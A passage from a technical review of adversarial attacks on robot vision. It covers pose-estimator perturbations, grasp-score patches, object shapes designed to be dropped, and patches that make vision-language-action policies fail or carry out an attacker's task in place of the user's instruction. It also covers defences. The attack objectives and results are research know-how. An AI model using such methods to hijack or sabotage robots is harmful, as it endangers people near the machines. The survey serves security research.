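|---|---|---|---|
| GDRNet | Colour | 93.69 | 0.35 |
| CDPN | Colour | 88.85 | 11.05 |
| PVNet | Colour | 85.34 | 18.60 |
| DenseFusion | Colour and depth | 95.34 | 94.79 |
| PVN3D | Colour and depth | 99.32 | 93.05 |
| FFB6D | Colour and depth | 99.78 | 89.45 |

Under attack, GDRNet estimated no poses correctly for 11 of the 13 objects. PVNet's results varied much more, from 0.19% for a drill to 41.47% for an iron.

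The choice of what to attack strongly affected PVNet's accuracy. On images of a bench vise, PVNet was right 99.52% of the time without an attack and 19.65% of the time with U6DA. A standard gradient attack on the same UNet reduced PVNet's accuracy to 51.93%, and an earlier method for transferring attacks between tasks reduced it to 91.18%. Accuracy also depended on the stand-in network, ranging from 14.92% to 46.12% with other segmentation networks or combinations of them. Using all four networks together lowered accuracy less than using the UNet alone.

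U6DA is a black-box attack, since it needs nothing from the pose estimators, but the attacker was well informed. Zhang and colleagues trained the UNet on LINEMOD images of the same objects and chose the shift distance by testing on PVNet. An attacker with only a few photographs of the objects would probably do worse.

The scores also don't convert directly into failed grasps. For an object 20 cm across, the cut-off is 2 cm, so a 3 cm error fails the benchmark, but a gripper with a 4 cm tolerance could still grasp the object. Zhang and colleagues don't report the errors in centimetres, but they measured how often the bench vise's estimated pose was within both 5 cm and 5° of the truth. This fell almost to zero when the attack could change values by more than 20 levels. Errors that large would make many grasps fail, although nobody tested the attack on a robot.

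In one experiment, training that made a network better at estimating the poses of partly hidden objects also left it slightly less accurate under an optimised perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of GDRNet on LINEMOD Occlusion, in which other objects partly hide the target. One version was trained on real photographs and simple synthetic images, the other on real photographs and physically realistic renderings. Without an attack, the first version got 47.39% of poses right and the second 56.15%. Under the U6DA attack, the first got 9.57% right and the second 5.44%.

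### Why rejecting outliers did not save PVNet and CDPN

The solver behind PVNet and CDPN has a reputation for tolerating bad data. It solves the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem, which is to find the pose that best explains where known 3D points appear in an image. For a model point $X$ that appears at pixel $(u, v)$, the pose has to satisfy

$$s\,(u, v, 1)^\top = K(RX + T),$$

where $K$ describes the camera's optics and $s$ is the point's distance along the viewing direction. A few matches between pixels and model points are enough to determine $R$ and $T$.

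Some matches will be wrong, so the solver uses RANSAC (random sample consensus). It picks a few matches at random, computes a pose from them, and counts how many of the remaining matches agree with that pose. After many repetitions it keeps the pose with the most support. If a share $w$ of the matches is correct and each sample contains $n$ of them, the chance that at least one of $N$ samples has no wrong matches is

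$$1 - (1 - w^n)^N .$$

If half the matches are wrong and each sample contains four matches chosen at random, 50 samples give a 96% chance that at least one contains only correct matches. That sample yields roughly the right pose, which the other correct matches then support. Wrong matches rarely agree on a different pose when their errors are unrelated.

This reasoning fails when the wrong matches agree with one another. Suppose a perturbation moves every predicted keypoint 40 pixels to the right. For an object 90 cm away and a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, this corresponds to a shift of 40 × 90 / 600 = 6 cm. A pose 6 cm to the right of the true one then fits nearly all the matches, so RANSAC selects it. A single perturbation can shift the matches in the same direction because they all come from one network processing one image.

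U6DA seems to have had roughly this effect on PVNet. Zhang and colleagues published pictures of PVNet's intermediate output for two objects, the bench vise and a cat figurine, which show that the attack moved the predicted outline and slightly deformed it. They didn't measure how far the keypoints moved, and they show no such pictures for CDPN, so for CDPN the explanation is only a plausible guess. GDRNet's outlines broke up more severely. GDRNet also uses a network instead of the geometric solver, which may partly explain its lower score, but the three systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

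Two simple ways of cleaning the images did not help either. For the bench vise, shuffling some of the pixels raised PVNet's score from 19.65% to 20.25%, and JPEG compression lowered it to 1.74%. Some of that loss may come from the compression rather than the attack, because Zhang and colleagues give no score for compressed images without an attack.

### What changes when the robot also measures depth

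The three estimators that use depth lost far less accuracy, probably because altering the colours does not change the measured depths. Even if the altered colours cause errors in the network, the measured points on the object's surface are still in the right place.

Scores for some objects fell much further than the averages, however. PVN3D's score for the drill fell from 99.30% to 49.85%, and FFB6D's score for an ape figurine fell from 98.76% to 51.71%. DenseFusion never lost more than about 2.6 points on any object, but this may be partly because of how it was tested. It relies on a separate segmentation network for the object's outline, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether that network received the attacked image or the original. If it received the original, the perturbation never reached segmentation, the step it was best suited to disrupt.

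The results show that a perturbation of the colour image, computed on a colour-only stand-in, transfers poorly to these three networks. They don't show that the networks resist attack. Zhang and colleagues left the depth image untouched, and they didn't design the attack for models that combine colour with depth. PVN3D, FFB6D and DenseFusion are neural networks with gradients of their own, and an attacker with access to those gradients could optimise both kinds of input. (The same gap limits what the result implies for GRIP, which also relies on depth.)

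### Networks that score grasps

Many grasping systems choose a grasp without identifying the object or estimating its pose. A typical network takes an image and predicts, for every pixel, a quality score for a grasp centred there, along with the gripper's angle and opening. In the training data, pixels in the middle third of each marked grasp have a score of 1 and all others have a score of 0. The robot carries out the grasp with the highest score, so an attacker who can raise or lower scores controls which object the robot picks up first.

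In *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks* (2024), Alharthi and Brandão adapted attacks on image classifiers to networks that predict grasp quality. Wang and colleagues, the group behind AdvGrasp, report that these attacks lowered the predicted quality of grasps by changing the intensity of a single pixel or by placing a barely visible sphere in the real scene. Placing the sphere requires no access to the robot's software.

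Wang and colleagues object that this attacks a prediction, whereas grasping is a physical process. In their example, a highly rated grasp fails and a poorly rated one succeeds, so a lower score need not mean a worse grip. But the robot still acts on the ranking. If an attack lowers the score of every good grasp on the intended object, the robot may reach for something else, even if the intended object would have been easy to hold. Two studies from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology use this effect for a protective purpose.

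### Patches that keep the gripper away from hands

A grasp-scoring network may rate a human hand as a good thing to grasp, or choose an object that a hand is about to touch. Finding the hand in the image and setting its scores to zero addresses only the first error, because the scores of nearby objects stay the same. *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (Li, Beuran and Chong, 2025) uses an adversarial patch to lower the scores of nearby objects as well.

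Their method depends on something that they had noticed in earlier experiments. When an object with a high score comes within about 0.5 to 1 cm of one with a lower score, the network lowers the second object's score further, sometimes to almost zero on contact. Li and colleagues therefore made the hand look extremely graspable to the network. They optimised a patch over a whole dataset of grasping images, with the network's parameters fixed, by minimising a loss whose main part is

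$$-\,\mathrm{mean}(Q^p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(Q^p),$$

where $Q^p$ holds the predicted scores inside the patch. Minimising it makes the scores high and even. Two further terms keep the pattern smooth and bring the lowest score inside the patch up to the highest score outside it.

On the robot, software finds the hand in each camera frame and fills its outline with the patch digitally, so nobody has to wear or print anything. A short run of projected gradient descent then adapts the pattern to the hand's current shape, with changes limited to 8 levels out of 255. The network scores the altered image, the software sets the hand's scores to zero, and the robot picks the best remaining grasp.

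Li and colleagues held a hand within 0.5 cm of whichever of two objects the network rated higher. In 100 trials with ten pairs of objects, the original network chose a grasp away from both the hand and the object next to it 13 times. Setting the hand's scores to zero raised this to 15, and the patch method raised it to 88. In tests with 39 objects, the success rate fell with distance, from 93.3% when the hand touched the object to 81.0% at 0.5 cm, 47.6% at 1 cm and 17.4% at 2 cm.

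In ten moderately cluttered scenes, the robot's grasps collided with the hand in 62% of attempts with the original network and in 16% with the patch. In denser scenes with several hands, the comparison was with simpler precautions:

| Method | Collisions in 150 attempts |
|---|---|
| Also ignore a 10-pixel margin around each hand | 50.7% |
| Reduce scores gradually across a 15-pixel margin | 36.7% |
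| Adversarial patch | 13.3% |

The patch was clearly better than both, but the margins were narrow. Li and colleagues chose 10 pixels because a wider margin, though safer, would shrink the area in which the robot could work. A collision rate of roughly one in seven attempts is also far too high for a system that works beside people without other protection.

That method used colour images only. Xie and colleagues extended it to RGB-D networks in 2026 with their pair of patches. The two occupy the same place in the colour and depth images, and a single loss trains both. Since grasping networks tend to react more strongly to depth than to colour, Xie and colleagues rescale the colour gradients during the final adaptation to the hand, so that both patches contribute. They also let the depth values change more at greater distances, where a depth camera is noisier:

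$$\epsilon'(d) = \epsilon\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the measured depth, $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest depths in the image, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the limit grows.

Xie and colleagues measured the share of pixels inside the patch that scored above 0.5. Across five networks, it ranged from 70.1% to 97.2% on a dataset of single objects and from 85.7% to 97.6% on a dataset of cluttered scenes. The evidence for the individual refinements is mixed. They tested three, each on three networks, and each refinement made the result worse for one network. For example, rescaling the gradients raised the share from 90.6% to 93.1% for one network but lowered it from 88.4% to 85.3% for another.

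In the robot trials, a hand approached the target object, withdrew and approached again. The robot had to turn away, come back and turn away a second time. It succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts with the basic patches and in 23 of 25 with patches adapted to the hand's shape. This difference could easily be chance. Xie and colleagues ran no trials without a patch, so the improvement over an unprotected RGB-D network is unknown.

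The main security lesson of both studies is that a patch can change the order in which a robot grasps objects in a real, cluttered scene, even when the network also uses depth. The protective version becomes dangerous if someone leaves out the step that sets the hand's scores to zero, because the hand is then the highest-scoring target on the table. An attacker using the same method would need the network's gradients and control of the camera feed. Li, Chong and another colleague have also studied an attack in which a backdoor planted in the network manipulates the scores, and so the grasping order.

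### Objects that are hard to hold

All of these attacks give the robot a false estimate of the scene, so a good enough recognition system could in principle defeat them. AdvGrasp, the shape attack by Wang and colleagues, instead changes the object so that a grasp that used to work fails physically.

In earlier related work, *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019) designed objects that resemble a given object but are much harder for a particular grasp planner to grasp. IEEE Spectrum reported that they made one by taking a solid with triangular and square faces and moving its corners at random until no two surfaces directly faced each other, which leaves a two-fingered gripper with nothing to squeeze. The planner had predicted that its grasps on the test objects would succeed every time. AdvGrasp is narrower because it starts from one specific grasp and looks for a small,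 smooth deformation that spoils it.

The physics is easiest to follow for two fingers that press on opposite sides of an object with force $N$ each. Friction lets each finger carry a load of at most $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, so holding a mass $m$ requires

$$2\mu N \ge mg, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

To hold a 1 kg object, each of the two fingers must press with at least about 8.2 newtons, given the friction coefficient of 0.6 that Wang and colleagues used in simulation. This figure applies only if the object's weight acts on the line between the fingers. If the centre of mass lies to one side, gravity also twists the object in the grip, and the fingers have to press harder to stop it from turning.

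AdvGrasp changes the object's shape to move its centre of mass away from the grasp. It also tilts the surfaces near the fingers, so a smaller outside push or twist can dislodge the object. A random search moves control points around the object and keeps changes that weaken the grasp, with a penalty for rough surfaces. The attack doesn't need access to the robot's neural network.

Wang and colleagues simulated grasps on 20 objects. Holding a strawberry with a two-fingered gripper initially took a force of 8.3 newtons per kilogram, close to the theoretical minimum, but 33.2 after the deformation. For a knife, the force needed rose from 9.9 to 39.9 newtons, and the largest outside force that the grip could withstand from any direction fell from 33 to 10 newtons. The attack was unreliable, as six of the 20 objects needed less force afterwards. For one of them, a toy aeroplane, the force halved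 from 29.2 to 14.6 newtons.

They also 3D-printed two of the objects, with and without the deformation, and added lead balls to bring each print to 1 kg. With a force of 20 newtons, the gripper lifted the ordinary soup can and dropped the deformed one. With 30 newtons, it lifted the ordinary version of the other object and dropped the deformed version. Each force was more than the original shape needed in simulation and less than the deformed shape needed (16.2 and 32.0 newtons for the can), so the tests agree with the simulation. A gripper that squeezed harder might have lifted both versions.

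Even if a robot estimates the deformed can's pose to the millimetre, it will drop the can if it uses the grasp and force that suited the original. Better perception of shape would help somewhat. Wang and colleagues tested the old grasp on the new object, but a robot that measured the altered surface could look for a different one. However, PointNetGPD, a network that rates grasps from the shape near the fingers, failed to identify many of the grasps that the deformation had ruined. A camera can't detect a hidden weight, such as a lead ball inside an otherwise normal can, which would also move the can's centre of mass. The robot would have to notice the can slipping or turning in its fingers, and then tighten its grip or put the can down.

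## Are robots that turn images directly into actions vulnerable too?

Optimised patches can make VLA policies fail in every simulated rollout, and some attacks also work on real robots. It is harder to tell whether the policy has misidentified an object, because it outputs only movements. Pose estimators and grasping networks output a pose or a score for each grasp, so researchers who attack them can measure the error directly.

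### From an image and a sentence to a movement

Current VLA policies commonly have three parts, which *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* sets out. A visual encoder divides the camera image into small square tiles and converts each tile $i$ into a list of numbers $p_i$, called an embedding. A language encoder converts each word or word fragment $j$ of the instruction into an embedding $w_j$. A large model pretrained on text and images then processes both lists together and produces the action:

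$$A = f(p_1,\dots,p_N,\;w_1,\dots,w_M).$$

OpenVLA chooses an action much as a language model chooses its next word. It divides the permitted range of each position and rotation value into 256 equal bins and predicts one bin for each value. Other policies compute the numbers directly. A third group, which includes the widely used policy π0, relies on flow matching. These policies start from random noise $x(0)$ and adjust it step by step along a learned direction $v$,

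$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = v(x, \tau \mid \text{image, instruction}),$$

until $x(1)$ is a usable action. Many policies output a series of movements at once before they process the next image.

An image classifier is wrong as soon as another label scores highest, but a perturbation that moves OpenVLA's prediction to the neighbouring bin changes the action value by only about 0.007, which hardly affects the movement. The policy also keeps receiving new images, so it can recover from a brief disturbance. An attacker therefore needs to cause large errors, or errors that persist over many steps.

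If the arm reaches past the can, the policy may have mistaken another object for the can, misjudged the position of the can or its own gripper, or stopped following the instruction. The failure rate doesn't distinguish between these errors. It helps to know which object the arm went to, when the task failed, and whether a harmless pattern in the same place would have had the same effect.

### Pushing actions away from the correct ones

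Wang and colleagues attacked OpenVLA's action output directly. For each action value they target, they find the end of the permitted range farthest from the correct value and optimise a patch that moves the output towards it. If the correct value is 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, the patch pushes the output towards −1. The attacker needs access to all the model's parameters.

Wang and colleagues made the patch with the version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO's longest tasks. When they used it on the versions trained for the other three suites, every rollout failed too. But a simpler attack, which only made the correct bins less likely, already caused 99.5% of rollouts to fail. The more elaborate objective mainly made the errors larger, raising the average deviation from 11.4% to 17.9% of the largest possible one. This matters for safety because larger unexpected movements are more dangerous.

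They also tried to hold individual action values at zero. Doing this to any one of the three position values made more than 99% of rollouts fail, but doing it to rotation about one of the axes made 67.6% fail. Many tasks apparently need little rotation about that axis, so the robot can sometimes finish even when an attack controls part of its output.

These simulations pasted the patch at a fixed position in the image, chosen to avoid covering the objects or the robot. A pasted patch never changes its apparent size or angle, and the arm can't pass in front of it, so the attack is easier than it would be with a printed pattern on a table.

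### Disrupting the match between image and instruction

The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, needs only the parameters of the encoders. The attacker doesn't have to know how the policy represents actions or which arm it controls. One part of the objective measures how far the patch changes the similarity between image tiles and words:

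$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j)\big|,$$

where $p'_i$ is the embedding of tile $i$ after the patch has been added. A large value means that the tiles showing the can may no longer match the word "can" as they did before. The other part moves the image embeddings away from their original values, whatever the instruction.

The table gives the percentage of failed rollouts, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The patch covers about 5% of the image. OpenVLA uses one camera, while π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, also use a wrist camera. Each camera image received its own patch. In the last column, the attacker had only the base model from which the policy was later fine-tuned.

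| Policy | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch | EDPA patch made on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 | 75.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 | 29.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 | 23.9 |

The patches made on π0's base model caused only a few more failures than random ones, so fine-tuning removed most of the attack's effect on that policy. The random patch also harms OpenVLA far more here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where 28.3% of rollouts failed. EDPA patches can cover important objects, as the paper acknowledges. A random patch in the same place would hide them too, so some of the failures in the table probably occur just because the patch blocks the view.

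Maps of the model's attention show that the words of the instruction attended mainly to the arm and the relevant objects when there was no patch or a random one. With an EDPA patch, their attention moved largely to the patch. The maps cover only a few examples, but they suggest that the patch disrupts much more than the recognition of one object.

EDPA optimises its patch over a whole dataset, but *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has only the opening of a rollout. This second patch disrupts the link between the instruction and the target object and makes the arm's path more curved. It significantly reduced success for the rest of the task, in simulation and on a real robot.

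### Redirecting the robot to another task

For a VLA policy, the equivalent of a targeted attack is to make the robot complete a different task without changing the user's instruction. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one such attack, called TRACO.

Earlier attacks of this kind tried to make the policy reproduce actions recorded while the robot carried out the attacker's chosen task. But the perturbation also changes where the arm goes, so the recorded actions may be wrong for its new position. TRACO repeatedly runs the robot under attack, gives the model the attacker's instruction at the positions the arm actually reached, and uses the model's outputs in place of the recorded actions. The attacker needs full access to the model and the ability to run it many times.

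Ye and colleagues tested five policies on LIBERO. With changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 across the whole image, the robot completed the attacker's task in 85.2% of rollouts in the scenes used to make the perturbation and 75.9% in new scenes. An earlier attack succeeded in 46.9% and 43.2%, and random noise almost never did. Patches were less effective, at 53.5% and 50.6%, and improved less on the earlier attack. For one of the five policies, the earlier patch worked slightly better.

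In one pair of tasks, the robot is told to place an object somewhere but turns on a stove instead. The perturbation seems to override the instruction, since confusing one object with another can't explain results like this.

A sixth policy, InstructVLA, writes out some reasoning before it acts, which an engineer can inspect. The attacker always tried to make the robot pick up a different object, such as an orange instead of an apple. A patch optimised only for the action redirected 12.8% of rollouts in familiar scenes. When Ye and colleagues also optimised for the written reasoning, the success rate rose to 72.8%, but it fell to 19.6% when the user worded the same instruction differently. The patch probably depends on the particular combination of image and sentence, since rewording should matter much less if the patch simply made the orange look like an apple.

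Redirection also transferred poorly. The same patches redirected at most 12% of rollouts on a variant of InstructVLA that produced no reasoning text and received the arm's position as an extra input.

### Mistaking the patch for the robot's own arm

Patches optimised against OpenVLA often look like parts of a robot arm, although the optimisation does not aim for this. Wang and colleagues suspected that this happens because the training data show too few robots from too few angles. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific explanation. A policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement towards an object. If it mistakes the patch for the arm, it plans every movement from the wrong starting point.

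The attack weakens the image features of the real arm and makes the patch's features resemble those of an arm. The patch was optimised on one model and tested on 12 others from three policy families that represent actions differently. On average, 63.68% of rollouts failed, at least 42 percentage points more than with earlier attacks. Even an unoptimised picture of a robot arm transferred better than several of the optimised patches.

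The detection experiment described earlier fits this explanation, because the attack on OpenVLA lost most of its effect when it had to preserve the robot's own image features. The evidence is still indirect, since Fu and colleagues infer the mistake from attention maps and from how well the patches transfer, and don't measure where the policy locates its arm. If they are right, a robot could recognise every object on the table and still miss the can because it has misjudged the position of its arm.

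### A patch that disrupts the object above it

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an attack on one particular object. (This is not the group that built the can-grasping robot.) The patch is a 25 cm square that lies flat on the table beneath an object. The simulator renders it in correct perspective for both the main camera and the wrist camera, and the object and the arm can hide parts of it. The patch stays in place when the robot picks the object up.

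They optimised the pattern with full access to one policy, FastWAM, on LIBERO's longest tasks. FastWAM is a world action model, a type of policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. They aimed to change FastWAM's internal representation as much as possible just before the policy computes an action. They made two patches, each with a different measure of that change, and then used them on four other policies without any information from those policies.

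The table gives the percentage of successful rollouts for one of the two patches, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The results for the other patch are similar. The last column gives the range over three places on the tabletop that stay fixed wherever the objects are.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch under the object | Optimised patch under the object | Optimised patch elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
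| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 | 73.3–85.8 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 | 81.3–91.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 | 74.8–90.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 78.0–87.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 | 50.5–82.5 |

Both the pattern and its position matter. LaWAM lost 7 percentage points with a random square under the object and 8 to 18 with the optimised square elsewhere, but 62 with the optimised square under the object. FastWAM is more easily disturbed, and lost 33 points with the random square alone.

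Liu, Lin and colleagues then took six tasks in which the robot has to move two objects, and shifted only the patch, from under the first object to under the second. Over 300 rollouts with five policies, the robot completed the whole task only 10 times with one patch and 7 times with the other. In 87% and 90% of the failed rollouts, it still did what the task required with the first object. Videos showed that most failures happened while it was handling the second. By moving the patch, an attacker can therefore choose which object the robot fails to handle.

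This is good evidence that the disruption is local, but weak evidence that the policy confuses one object with another. If it did, the arm should make a particular mistake, such as reaching for the milk instead of the cream cheese, but Liu, Lin and colleagues don't report how often the arm went to each of the other objects. The results would look the same if the policy still recognised the second object but misjudged its position by a few centimetres, or if the bright pattern around the object made its edges harder to detect. The wrist camera may add to the effect, because it gets a close view of the patch only when the arm approaches the second object, after the first is already in place.

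The relocation test also has no random patch for comparison, even though a random square beneath the first object lowered the five policies' average success on these longer tasks from 92% to 61%. With four other optimised patterns in the same position, between 11% and 47% of rollouts succeeded. The pattern therefore matters a great deal, but it can interfere strongly without making one thing look like another.

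An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by placing a similar object nearby and recording which object the gripper closes on and how far from its centre. It could also test whether the robot still moves the second object correctly when the patch is under the first. Until someone does this, local interference is the simpler explanation. For π0, the effect was less confined. The robot completed the first object's part in only 63% and 69% of failed rollouts, and the patch did considerable harm when placed in the middle of the table.

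### Textured objects and moving cameras

A flat patch looks thin and distorted from the side, and a wrist camera keeps changing its angle. Two groups have therefore optimised the surfaces of solid objects instead.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a sphere with a radius of 3 cm against π0 and RDT, a policy for robots with two arms. They optimised its texture over about a week of repeated simulated tasks, using only the models' outputs. Across 13 tasks, the sphere cut average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the policy and the difficulty of the scene. On a clean table, π0's success rate fell from about 77% to 37%. With varied lighting, materials and irrelevant objects, it fell from about 36% to 2%.

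The effect depended on how many of the robot's three cameras had the sphere in view. When only one did, success fell by 14 to 19 points. The wrist cameras mattered more than the overhead one. But Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain sphere, so an unknown part of the drop may come from simply having an unfamiliar ball in the workspace. Random-patch tests on other policies suggest that this part could be anything from a few points to a third of all rollouts.

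Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, provide clearer evidence that a robot can be made to go to the wrong object. They attacked a small network rather than a VLA policy. The network takes images from a wrist camera, and its only task is to reach a soup can. They optimised the texture of a mustard bottle so that the gripper would go to the bottle instead.

They compared the bottle with a flat pattern optimised in the same way. Seen from nearly straight above, the bottle drew the gripper to itself in 78% of attempts and the flat pattern in 73%. At angles of 70° to 90°, the rates fell to 34% for the bottle and 11% for the flat pattern. Over all angles, they averaged 58% and 40%.

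Another of their tests explains why the attack steers the gripper towards the bottle. When they optimised the texture only to disturb the robot's movements, the robot failed to reach the can in just 15% of attempts. The gripper turned away, the bottle left the camera's view, and the policy recovered. A texture that attracts the gripper stays in view. The texture also worked on three policies with different image networks, where the gripper went to the bottle in 57% to 71% of attempts, compared with 79% for the original network. However, all four networks had learned the same simple task.

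### Simulated and physical results

Four of these attacks have published results from both simulation and real robots. The measures differ between rows, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Attack | Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch against OpenVLA (Wang and colleagues) | Failed attempts | Up to 100% | Just over 43% |
| Redirecting patch against GR00T (Ye and colleagues) | Attacker's task completed | 48–51% | 53% (8 of 15) |
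| Sphere against RDT (Yang and colleagues) | Fall in success, same five tasks | 31 points | 26 points |
| Sphere against π0 (Yang and colleagues) | Fall in success, same five tasks | 39 points | 32 points |
| Textured cube or cylinder against a reaching policy (Lee and colleagues) | Gripper drawn to the object | 72–76% | 50–73% |

Wang and colleagues ran 100 physical trials of grasping, placing and manipulation with an industrial arm and a fixed webcam. They give no failure rate for the same trials without a patch, and OpenVLA fails often enough in simulation without one that some of the physical failures may not be due to the patch.

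Ye and colleagues had a better baseline, with an arm that picked up a toy bee on request in all 15 trials without a patch. With a printed patch on the wall, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. An earlier attack caused the same error in 4 of 15, but the difference between the two attacks could be chance. The physical result looks as strong as the simulated one, but it comes from a single pair of objects.

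Lee and colleagues tested their cube and cylinder in 30 trials in each of two settings, counting an attempt if the gripper came within 10 cm. The effect weakened but persisted when someone moved the object during the task, when other things hid 40% to 70% of it, or when the lighting kept changing. Liu, Lin and colleagues also printed both of their patches and report that the patches disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates.

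Physical attacks thus keep much of their strength, at least in small trials where the researchers placed the objects themselves. Most of these patterns are conspicuous, although *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion model to make patches look natural. An attacker with access to the camera feed can do more. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026), people steered robots, mostly in navigation tasks, by switching between patterns inserted in the video.

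### How well does retraining the encoder work?

The EDPA paper also contains a defence, which retrains the visual encoder and leaves the rest of the policy alone. If $E_0$ is the original encoder, $v$ an image and $v_\delta$ the same image with a patch, the new encoder $E$ minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert E(v) - E_0(v)\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert E(v_\delta) - E_0(v)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary images as they were, so that the rest of the policy still works. The second makes the embeddings of a patched image match those of the same image without the patch. During training, the attack keeps producing new patches and regularly restarts from a random pattern, so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore only one patch.

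The table gives the percentage of OpenVLA rollouts that failed. The last column is for Wang and colleagues' action-pushing patch, which the training did not include. Before the training, this patch caused 92.5% to 99.6% of rollouts to fail.

| LIBERO suite | No patch, original | No patch, retrained | EDPA, original | EDPA, retrained | Action-pushing patch, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 | 17.9 | 100 | 39.4 | 65.4 |
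| Object | 12.0 | 17.3 | 100 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| Goal | 26.9 | 22.8 | 100 | 73.9 | 91.6 |
| Long | 48.1 | 49.0 | 100 | 91.2 | 97.4 |

Without an attack, the defence raised the failure rate only slightly, by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Random patches became almost harmless, with 27.2% of rollouts failing, compared with 26.8% without a patch. Optimised patches remained a serious problem. Under EDPA, 65.8% of rollouts failed on average, and the robot hardly ever succeeded on the longest tasks.

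Even these figures may be too favourable, because the paper doesn't specify whether the test patches were optimised afresh against the retrained encoder. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a similarly trained policy, fresh patches roughly halved its success rate.

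## How does generative inference find an object that the detector gets wrong?

Generative inference leaves the network as it is and checks its output against a separate measurement, whereas adversarial training tries to stop the network from making mistakes. If the robot has a 3D model of a drinks can, a graphics program can compute the depths the camera would measure with the can in any given pose. A pose whose predicted depths match the measured ones is probably right, even if the detector assigned almost no confidence to that part of the image.

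The difficulty is the number of possible poses. Suppose the robot divides the space above a table, 1 m by 1 m and 30 cm high, into 1 cm steps, and each of three rotation angles into 10° steps. It then has about 7 billion poses to compare for every object. A detector can narrow the search, but a search limited to the detector's choices cannot correct the detector's mistakes. Researchers at the University of Michigan, later joined by a group at Brown University, worked on this problem in three successive systems: SUM (2017), the SAND filter (2018) and GRIP (2019).

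### Searching with weighted guesses

All three systems use a form of particle filter. Elfring, Torta and van de Molengraft (2021), in *Particle Filters*, describe the method as approximating a probability distribution with a finite set of samples, or particles. Here each sample is one complete guess at the object's pose, with a weight that reflects how plausible it is. The samples can form separate clusters, for example if the can might be at either end of the table. The main drawbacks are the computation required and the poor approximation with too few samples.

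The filter can't draw samples from the distribution it is trying to find, because that distribution is unknown. It draws them from a substitute, the importance density $q(x)$, and corrects for the difference through the weights:

$$w(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution it wants. If the substitute produces too many samples in one region, each of them gets a lower weight. The correction works only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever $p(x)$ is. A region with no samples has nothing to weight.

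In these robot systems, the detector's boxes determine where the samples start. A confidence threshold sets $q(x)$ to zero everywhere outside the boxes that pass it, so a can in a rejected box never gets a sample.

### SUM and the objects it could not recover

Earlier work by the Michigan group assumed that the robot already knew which objects were on the table. *SUM* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption and let the pose search correct some of the detector's errors. One program proposes boxes from the contours in the colour image, and a neural network then gives each box a probability for every known object. SUM removes a label if its probability is less than a tenth of the highest one in the same box. For example, if a box had probabilities of 0.60 for shampoo, 0.30 for bleach and 0.04 for sugar, SUM would remove only the sugar label.

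SUM runs a separate particle filter with 625 samples for each remaining label. The filter renders the object in each sampled pose and counts the measured points that lie within 8 mm of the rendered surface. In one of the paper's examples, the same box has shampoo and bleach as candidate labels, and SUM chooses bleach because its combined probability, which includes the fit to the depth data, is higher. SUM can therefore reject many false positives, which are boxes that have the wrong label or contain no real object.

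SUM also carries its estimates from one robot action to the next. After the robot tries to move a bottle, SUM places some of the bottle's samples around the intended destination, in case the move succeeded, and keeps others near the old position, in case it failed. Samples for all other objects stay roughly where they were. In one trial, a spray bottle slipped from the gripper, and SUM estimated its pose again so that the robot could pick it up.

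SUM can't recover an object that the detector missed (a false negative), because it never starts a filter for that object. It could start one if the detector recognised the object in a later image, but the depth data from the first image can't help. The paper on the SAND filter points out that a bad first estimate can also persist, because SUM matches its existing filters to new boxes partly by how much the new boxes overlap with the old ones.

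### Keeping every box

Sui, Ye and Jenkins (2018), in *Never Mind the Bounding Boxes, Here's the SAND Filters*, removed the threshold. (SAND stands for "sampling the network density".) Their detector scales the colour image to several sizes and slides a classifier across each of them. This produces heatmaps in which every pixel stands for a box, with a probability for each known object. A second branch of the network chooses one of seven height-to-width ratios for the box. The exact edges of an object are hard to predict when other things partly cover it, so the depth search finds them instead of the detector.

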